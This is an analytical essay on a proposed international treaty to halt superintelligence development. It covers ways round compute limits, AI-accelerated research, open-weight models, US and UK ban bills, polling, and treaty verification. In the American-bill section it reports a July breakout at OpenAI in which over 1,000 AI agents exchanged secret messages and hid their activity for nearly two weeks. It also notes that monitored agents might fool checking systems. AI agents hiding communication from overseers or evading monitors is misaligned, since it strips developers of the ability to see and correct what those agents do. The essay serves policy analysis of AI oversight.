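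Getting honest answers would be harder. The draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and someone working on a secret state project is unlikely to confess in front of that state's officials. The researcher might talk later from abroad, which is why the draft also offers informants asylum. Governments could also give former AI researchers other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

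### Ideas that need few people and few chips

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but they concede that a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The history of the transformer suggests that the same could be true of an advance within deep learning. The 2017 paper that introduced it had eight authors, who trained their largest model for three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. That run used hundreds of times less computation than the smallest run the treaty would require to be reported.

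Most progress, however, comes from running many experiments, and experiments need chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

According to the formula, a secret programme with a tenth of a leading company's researchers and a thousandth of its computation would progress at about 1.3% of the company's speed. Limits on chips would therefore slow research into algorithms even if the research ban failed. A small group would also struggle to find out whether its idea still worked in a large model, since the test run would be illegal and inspectors might detect it.

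The formula describes steady progress by large organisations and is little help in estimating the chance that a group as small as eight people has a very good idea. Article IX could probably make a fast, open field slow and secretive, but it could not assure either government that nobody had made a discovery that would defeat the limits.

### Training on scattered chips

Another way around the limits is to spread a training run over many small groups of chips in different places. A method called DiLoCo makes this practical over slow connections by having each group train its own copy of the model and combine results with the others only occasionally. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that the groups can take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the data they send by up to 500-fold.

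The method becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Using eight groups instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. By a simple extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a normal data centre to produce the same model.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training on hardware that volunteers contribute. They warn that both could make AI development harder to detect and shut down. A government planning to cheat would be more likely to use its own clusters, because volunteers would know about the project.

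The treaty already counts chips as one cluster if they work on a task together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that this rule is hard to enforce. Each group of chips could stay below sixteen H100-equivalents, and if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network.

MIRI's remedy is to limit memory as well as speed. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, would now have to be registered. An Nvidia H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an unregistered cluster could contain nine H200s rather than sixteen. Using a simulator built on published experiments, MIRI calculates that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

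Such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks it very unlikely that all the technicians would keep quiet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends forensic accounting, which could expose the purchases made to build the network.

This answer is convincing for a frontier-scale run, but the treaty's limit is far lower. Ten hidden groups of sixteen H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months, allowing for the lost efficiency. The chips would have cost about $5 million in 2025. A company or a government could keep ten sites secret much more easily than ten thousand. At present, the resulting model would be well behind the frontier, so the danger from small networks depends on how well the research ban works.

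### AI systems that speed up AI research

Article IX provides for tracking people, which assumes that people do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to advance superintelligence substantially through inference. If models became capable of this, limits on training would not be enough.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that this premise has weakened. A small team spent 11 weeks studying employee surveys and internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training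 computation did not explain the acceleration.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than deciding what to research.

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' work, because progress also comes from bigger training runs, and better training methods depend on more than researchers' labour. She estimates that AI lets Anthropic's researchers work perhaps ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

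Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips would account for part of the acceleration. He estimates that AI itself would account for less than half. That would still be a substantial contribution to AI development, which is enough to undermine the drafters' premise.

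The change may already have begun by the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold. The treaty paper appeared in the IASEAI proceedings on 15 July, still describing the proposal as technically sufficient if implemented at once.

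Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress, whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and has begun to find algorithms that specialists missed. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. Both gains were small, but the research ban is meant to stop improvements like the second, and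 today's models are much more capable.

AI agents that do research are also a problem for Article IX. If one person can direct many of them, an official who monitors that person's job will learn little about what the agents are working on.

None of this shows that today's models could build superintelligence by themselves. Anthropic made its gains with thousands of skilled staff and enormous numbers of chips. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He thinks AI might be less than a year from fully improving itself, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. Outsiders may also find it harder to tell how close that point is, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that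 the relevant abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure.

### What controls on inference would involve

To control inference, inspectors would need to know what a model was being used for as well as whether anyone was training it. Scher and colleagues note that many companies already check whether users are trying to make biological weapons, but say they don't know how complete those checks are. They warn that monitoring inference could become much more expensive, or even impossible, as models improve.

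AI research would be harder to recognise than weapons work because much of it looks like ordinary programming. Someone who asks a model to speed up numerical code may want to forecast the weather or train another model. Inspectors would have to look at whole projects, and so would see more of their owners' secrets. In a 2026 paper, MIRI's researchers see promise in automated reviews that protect private data and involve people only when necessary. Such a system would have to be very hard to fool, since the AI agents it checked might be as capable as the system.

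The draft also has a gap because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting and other techniques that do not change a model's weights. The drafters recognise that a new way of prompting could make an old model much more capable, and they want the Coalition Technical Body to watch for this. But the list of restricted research covers only training methods and chips, so research into better ways of organising old models into research teams could remain legal.

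Limiting the computation available for experiments might be easier than judging every conversation, and Tadepalli favours rules of this kind. By his formula, a tenfold increase in research labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and a tenfold cut in computation for experiments would cancel most of that gain. The draft limits individual training runs but not the total computation a laboratory may use for small ones. A cap on the total would restrict both human and AI researchers, and inspectors could enforce it without deciding what each experiment was for.

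### Models that nobody can recall

Controls at large data centres would do little about models that people run elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no government can be sure of deleting every copy.

Open-weight models are now close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around the start of September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

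Similar scores don't prove that Kimi would be equally useful for AI research, and Anthropic's staff also use stronger, unreleased models. But if July's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, governments should assume that a model of comparable ability is already available to download or soon will be.

Kimi also shows how much developers can gain without training a new model from scratch. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier at its release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Post-training was therefore enough for Moonshot to keep up with more than three months of frontier progress and narrow the gap by about a month. The treaty's limit on post-training would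 have prevented this only if Moonshot used more than 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI's new memory limit would make it harder to run some large models on unregistered clusters, a benefit that its post about scattered training does not mention. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, a common compressed format, they take up 1,500 gigabytes, more than an unregistered cluster could hold in its fast memory. Someone could compress the model further or run it slowly from ordinary memory, but would have trouble running a large team of AI researchers that way. Ergo, however, has only about a trillion parameters and would fit easily.

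### What a treaty signed now would have to add

A treaty signed in December 2026 would need lower limits to keep the safety margin that the drafters chose in August 2025. If methods had improved threefold a year, the upper limit on training would be about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest unmonitored cluster would have the computing power of 3.7 H100s, slightly less than one average Nvidia chip made in 2026. If methods had improved ninefold a year, the training limit would be about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors could hardly find every cluster that small, so governments would have to accept a smaller margin and rely more on the research ban.

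The permission to keep running old models would also need exceptions. Governments could let the strongest closed models answer customers' questions in monitored data centres but forbid their use for AI research, with records that both sides could check. If inspectors could not enforce that ban, governments would have to switch those models off, by the proposal's reasoning. Developers would also have to protect the weights from theft, since a stolen copy would be as hard to recall as a published one.

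Stopping the release of new frontier-level weights is the most urgent measure, and governments can do it before agreeing on a full treaty. They can lower a training limit or add inspectors to a data centre later, but they cannot take back a published model. At the current pace, every three months of negotiation would put models that match or nearly match today's best public ones permanently outside the treaty's control.

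## Whether the public and lawmakers can be persuaded

MIRI accepts that governments do not yet want a halt, but it is betting that people who come to understand the danger will demand one. *The Problem* describes governments and voters as having been caught "flat-footed" by the pace of AI, and MIRI wrote the essay to bring them up to date. People would have to be persuaded first that superintelligence could kill everyone, and then that a worldwide halt is the right response. Many people have accepted the first claim but not the second.

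### The book and its reviewers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was MIRI's biggest attempt to reach the public. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the book short and put their longer replies to objections in the online supplement, alongside the first treaty text. The book's website invited readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people signed up. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Yudkowsky and Soares promoted it in long interviews with hosts such as Ezra Klein and Sam Harris.

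*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* drew endorsements from well outside AI research, including from Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended the book while saying he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. His endorsement helped make the subject respectable, but it was not support for a halt.

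Reviewers disagreed about both the book's argument and its tone. David Shariatmadari reviewed it favourably in The Guardian, finding it clear even if its conclusions were hard to accept. Publishers Weekly thought the book's warning deserved attention but complained that it gave little space to opposing views. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, and in The Atlantic, Adam Becker called it "tendentious and rambling".

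Scott Alexander found the book's takeover story too much like dramatic science fiction, but he thought MIRI had a moral clarity that its more moderate allies lacked. Most people who work on AI safety are unsure how bad the danger is and look for the least bad compromise, while MIRI says plainly that the companies should stop. Shlegeris and MacAskill, who prefer smaller measures, saw the size of MIRI's demand as a weakness.

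*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well and drew praise from famous people, so it got attention. It's unclear how many readers changed their minds, because people who buy a book with that title are probably worried about AI already.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary released in 2026, could reach people who would never buy the book. MIRI did not make the film but promotes it on its website. The subtitle suggests that the film is more hopeful than the book.

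### Allies with their own campaigns

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

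The Statement is stricter than MIRI's position in one respect, because the public could keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied. It is less demanding in every other respect, with no limit on training, no inspectors and no plan for countries that refuse. People who would disagree about all of those measures could therefore still sign it.

Lawmakers have nevertheless used the Statement. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. In listing their reasons, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both the Statement and the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause.

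ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly through private briefings, has put more effort into persuading legislators than readers. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. The group counts more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters.

British parliamentarians discussed a ban well before anyone introduced a bill. In a January 2026 debate, a member of the House of Lords asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government's spokesman, Lord Leong, replied cautiously to a similar question in February, citing "considerable debate" about superintelligence and pointing to the work of the AI Security Institute, according to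 Parallel Parliament.

Other groups helped too. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two members of PauseAI, a protest group, for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Many campaigns were making similar arguments, so nobody can say how much of the change in Parliament is due to MIRI.

### The American bill

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They published the bill's text on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention MIRI or the book. It relies mostly on recent accidents, above all the July breakout at OpenAI. More than 1,000 AI agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages during the breakout,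 and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

The sponsors also cite promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Sanders and Casar say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. This is a little harsh on OpenAI, which paused its training after the July breakout.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second alternative closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft.

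A separate pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model.

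*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for individuals, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The pause is looser and shorter than MIRI's halt. Its threshold is ten times the draft treaty's upper limit, so a company could still train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120B. Once the department had its rules in place, companies with charters could resume training frontier models. Officials would then have to recognise superintelligence before anyone built it, and MIRI doubts that any test can do this. The sponsors' summary also contains no restriction on research into better training methods, so the threshold would weaken every year.

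Companies could not resume until the president had staffed the regulator, which creates an odd incentive. A president who opposed regulation would have to fill the regulator's posts to end the pause, while one who wanted a long pause could leave them empty.

Part of the bill might go much further than its sponsors suggest. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents in the July incident tried to hide what they were doing. Read literally, the ban could cover models that companies already sell. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which would be a far milder rule than a ban.

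Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

Even so, Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass. Republicans control Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The day before Sanders and Casar published their text, Trump told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence" and that whoever won the race for it would win outright. If the new name catches on, voters may think a ban on superintelligence is a ban on AI. Casar was already careful to say that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

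### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote, on 8 September. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech in favour of a new law.

His case is close to MIRI's. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article in The House magazine, he argued that nobody would control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". But he presented this mainly as a national security issue. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he told Parliament such an AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and that he borrowed the Brexit campaign's slogan about taking back control.

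The text published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its power over the state. It means an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can defeat, evade or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The bill also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources: the government would have to monitor computing power, and large suppliers would keep a register of their customers and what they use it for.
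- Skills: developers would have to take precautions against making models better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology.
- Accelerants: the bill would ban AI systems from doing AI research with substantial autonomy.

Under the bill, anyone who deliberately built superintelligence or deliberately worked on automated AI research could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Inspectors could test a model without letting its developer watch, which would make it harder to train models just to pass the tests. The bill would also bind the government, much as MIRI refuses to exempt states.

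The ban on automated research deals with a danger that MIRI's draft barely covers, but its wording leaves a large loophole. An AI counts as autonomous only if no person specified or approved its objectives and methods before each important stage. A company could let agents do nearly all the work as long as a manager signed off on their plans.

The bill may be too strict in other places. Deliberately making a model materially better at breaking into computers would count as helping to develop superintelligence, so a security firm that did this to find flaws in its clients' systems could be committing a crime. Good intentions would not be a defence.

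| | MIRI's draft treaty | American bill | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Temporary pause from 10^25 FLOP | No fixed number; rules about dangerous skills |
| Research | Restricts better training methods and AI chips | No limit in the sponsors' summary | Bans largely autonomous AI research |
| Duration | Until development can safely resume | Superintelligence ban permanent; pause ends once a regulator has rules | No end date |
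| Other countries | Binds all members, who also try to stop outsiders | Government must pursue agreements and export controls | Government must seek a worldwide ban |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would affect one of the leading developers. But the bill would not punish work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, and DeepMind's owner has many data centres elsewhere. To address this problem, both bills would require their governments to seek international agreements, though neither could make other countries sign.

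Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The list is impressive but covers only about one in twenty members of the two houses. It is also shorter than ControlAI's list of more than 125 people who had backed a milder demand, for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

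The government said the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel conceded that his bill might not produce an international agreement, but said it would force the government to face the threat.

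### What the polls show

Campaigners often say that the public is already on their side, and surveys give them some support. Three polls from 2025 asked about different things:

| Poll | Sample | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid developing "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
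| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Campaign groups commissioned the first and third polls and could choose questions that suited them. Still, only 5% of the Future of Life Institute's sample wanted fast, unregulated development to continue, and slightly different wording is unlikely to have raised that to a majority.

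Many more people support caution than support a ban. In the YouGov poll, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% wanted to outlaw smarter-than-human AI. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who never want superhuman AI and people who would accept it after enough testing. Some people in the second group might be satisfied with Amodei's plan for pacing.

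None of these questions described what a halt would involve, such as giving up better models for decades, restricting research or letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. People often support a goal in a survey and then oppose the measures needed to reach it. A more useful poll would describe MIRI's treaty, including its drawbacks and the argument that China might cheat, and ask the same people about pacing.

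The polls are also weak evidence of how people will vote. Politicians have less reason to act on an opinion that most voters hold weakly than on one that decides how a minority will vote. Some people who worry about AI are also worried about something other than superintelligence. In a 2026 survey by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. These people might vote against a data centre without wanting a treaty on superintelligence.

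All three polls in the table came before the July 2026 breakout, so support for a ban may have grown since. Sanders evidently thinks the issue can win votes. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that he wants candidates to start talking about it now. Cappelletti reports that several possible candidates for the 2028 presidential election had rushed out AI proposals of their own.

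### Whether an absolute demand helps or hurts

Campaigners disagree about whether MIRI should ask for so much. Some think that demanding a total halt makes smaller measures look reasonable, so a government that refuses a halt may agree to audits. Others worry that the demand will lead politicians to dismiss everyone who warns about AI as an extremist.

Experiments on other movements give the first view only limited support. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described fictional climate and animal-rights groups to 2,772 people. A radical group could increase support for a moderate one, but the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not radical demands. MIRI combines a radical demand with conventional tactics like books and draft laws, so the study gives little reason to think MIRI's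 demand makes moderates more popular. The study also does not show that the demand hurts moderates, and it measured the opinions of ordinary people rather than the choices of legislators under pressure.

Events in 2026 offer better evidence about legislators, and they count mainly against the fear that calls for a ban will discredit moderate proposals. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government, when it refused to support Sobel's ban, said it was exploring targeted measures against risks to national security. Sobel himself is pursuing both a moderate measure and a ban. Before introducing his bill, he proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies,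 two weeks after Sanders and Casar announced their ban.

This timing doesn't prove that the bans made the milder measures easier. The July breakout frightened supporters of both, and may have helped both more than any campaign did. Trump resisted government oversight of AI in general, so his opposition to a ban is not evidence that demanding one had hurt the chances of milder measures.

Some potential allies declined to endorse Sanders and Casar's ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, a group that favours an enforceable deal with China, said the two deserved credit for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach". Both sides of the dispute can cite his statement, because the ban gave him an occasion to ask for something milder but failed to win over someone who already wanted an international agreement.

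The ban could also become a partisan issue. In the United States it is now associated with two of the best-known progressives in Congress, but a treaty would need many Republican votes in the Senate. Sanders has tried to counter this by appearing at a conference with Bannon and comparing a deal with China to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. The Republicans with the power to pass his bill have so far not followed Bannon's example.

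How much these risks matter depends on what one expects from moderate measures. MIRI believes that audits and short delays would still end in extinction, so it sees little harm in making them less popular. Shlegeris expects such measures to reduce the danger substantially, so even a small chance of discrediting them is a serious concern for him. Better evidence about public opinion would not settle this disagreement, which comes from their different views of the danger.

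## Whether the United States and China would agree and stay in

Even if voters and lawmakers came to want a halt, the American and Chinese governments would both have to sign an agreement and keep to it, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to do so, but they think this would change if leaders understood the danger. The drafters call the incentive to cheat illusory because MIRI expects superintelligence to kill whoever builds it, though only leaders who think a catastrophe is likely would accept that argument.

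### A simple model of the race

The numbers here are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 1 to a government, the status quo is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If superintelligence has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, a government that races while its rival complies can expect

(1 − *p*) − *pC*

The expected value of racing is below 0, so complying is better, when the risk of catastrophe, *p*, is greater than 1/(1 + *C*), where *C* is how many times as bad a catastrophe is as victory is good. If *C* is 9, the threshold is 10%. A leader who puts the risk at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would race, while one who puts it at 20% would comply.

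Fear of cheating moves the line. Suppose the leader sees a probability *q* that the rival is racing in secret. Suppose also that losing the race is worth −1, that two racers have equal chances of winning, and that a second racer does not change *p*. Complying is then better only when

*p* > 1/(1 + (1 − *q*)*C*)

The line rises because complying does nothing to prevent a catastrophe if the rival is racing anyway.

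| Chance that the rival is cheating | Risk above which complying is better, if *C* = 9 | The same, if *C* = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 53% | 9% |

With *C* at 9, a leader who shared the MIRI leadership's 90% estimate of the risk would comply unless almost 99% sure that the other side was cheating. A leader who put the risk at 15% would abandon the treaty if the chance of cheating seemed higher than about 37%. Inspections therefore matter most for leaders who are worried but not convinced, the kind MIRI is most likely to have to work with.

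The model leaves out some important factors. Each government may think its own project is safer than its rival's, which makes racing more attractive to both. But racing each other may rush both into mistakes, which is a reason to hold back even if the other side cheats. A government that discovers cheating early can also respond before the other side wins, and much of the draft treaty is meant to make that possible.

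### How the draft would expose cheating

Article X relies heavily on spying. The United States and China would each use their own satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence to check on everyone, including each other. The Coalition Technical Body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and sensors or hide violations from them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 treaty on missile defences.

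People inside a secret project could also report it. Members could not punish informants or their families, and contracts requiring silence would be void. Other members would offer informants asylum and help them travel safely. The drafters cite two American precedents: a 1949 law that admits up to 100 defectors a year, and a 1992 law that offered 750 visas to former Soviet scientists, including weapons experts. They also consider paying informants, but warn that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

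If the evidence pointed to a particular site, any member could request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved it, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council changed the number. The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia a similar number, 18 a year, but their inspectors visited declared bases and did not have to search for hidden ones.

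A day's warning is enough time to erase a model and its training records. Inspectors would still find any undeclared chips, which are themselves a violation, but they might find nothing wrong at a declared site.

The two founders' vetoes over inspections of their own territory are a bigger problem. A host that agreed to an inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. If the draft adopted that rule, neither founder could stop an inspection alone. Both might then refuse to sign, since each could demand to see the other's military laboratories.

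Vetoing an inspection would make the other government more suspicious. In the model with *C* at 9, a leader who put the risk at 15% would start racing if a veto raised their suspicion from 20% to 50%. But a government might also refuse an inspection to protect unrelated military secrets, so a veto could destroy the agreement even if nobody had cheated.

### What a member would have to do to leave

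Under Article XV, a member could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to send its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Council approved, or make them permanently unusable under supervision. MIRI says these terms go beyond what it could readily find in earlier treaties.

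Such terms might work on a small country that depends on imported chips, but nobody could readily impose them on the United States or China. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which would have to give it up or destroy it to withdraw. A president who wanted to leave in order to race would keep the chips. The notice period would not help much either, because a government that still had its chips could start a forbidden training run the day it gave notice.

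Scher and colleagues suggest three ways to make leaving harder:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- Countries could put important AI infrastructure on the territory of third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

The first two need tamper-proof hardware that engineers have not yet developed. A kill switch would also let either government threaten the other's economy during an unrelated dispute, and hackers might take control of it. Hosting chips abroad needs no new technology, but the United States would have to move far more of them than China. It would give up its lead, which the drafters list among the agreement's drawbacks, and also its ability to recover that lead quickly.

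### How earlier treaties fared

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. After intelligence from other countries suggested that it had produced undeclared plutonium, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that it could leave after one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the sanctions imposed since then have not made it give up its weapons.

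Inspectors and spies had detected the problem 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. The response failed, even though the country was poor and faced much stronger ones. The draft treaty's longer notice period for withdrawal would not have helped, since North Korea ignored the shorter one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and by 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria joined in 2013, surrendered its declared weapons and, according to the convention's investigators, carried out further chemical attacks. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although the rules made one difficult to block. The procedure in Article X of MIRI's proposed agreement is easier to block, and governments may be just as reluctant to use it.

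The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989. His case is a good argument for offering asylum. But he defected 14 years after the convention took effect, which counts against MIRI's expectation that someone in a large secret project would soon talk.

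Treaties can also break down slowly. On-site inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it withdrew in 2019.

The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have worked better than the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors. This supports MIRI's emphasis on verification. But governments often took years to discover or respond to violations. Those delays were tolerable because one extra bomb or germ laboratory did not end the world, whereas a country with a large stock of chips might build a dangerous AI in months.

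### Taiwan and the countries outside the Council

The proposal to model inspections of Taiwan's chip factories on its nuclear inspections does not account for who would be in charge. The IAEA inspects the nuclear sites, but the Technical Body that would inspect the factories would answer to the United States and China. Taiwan would have to let an agency half controlled by Beijing into the factories that give other countries a strong reason to protect it. The Council could also limit how many chips those factories made. Taiwan would probably want American security guarantees in return, which China would oppose.

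Other countries could also create problems for the agreement, especially the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies are essential to the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to follow the United States and China in joining, because members would gain security and keep the use of AI chips. Countries that refused would face sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that powerful states would join only if it served their interests, and they don't specify which states might bargain for a seat on the Council.

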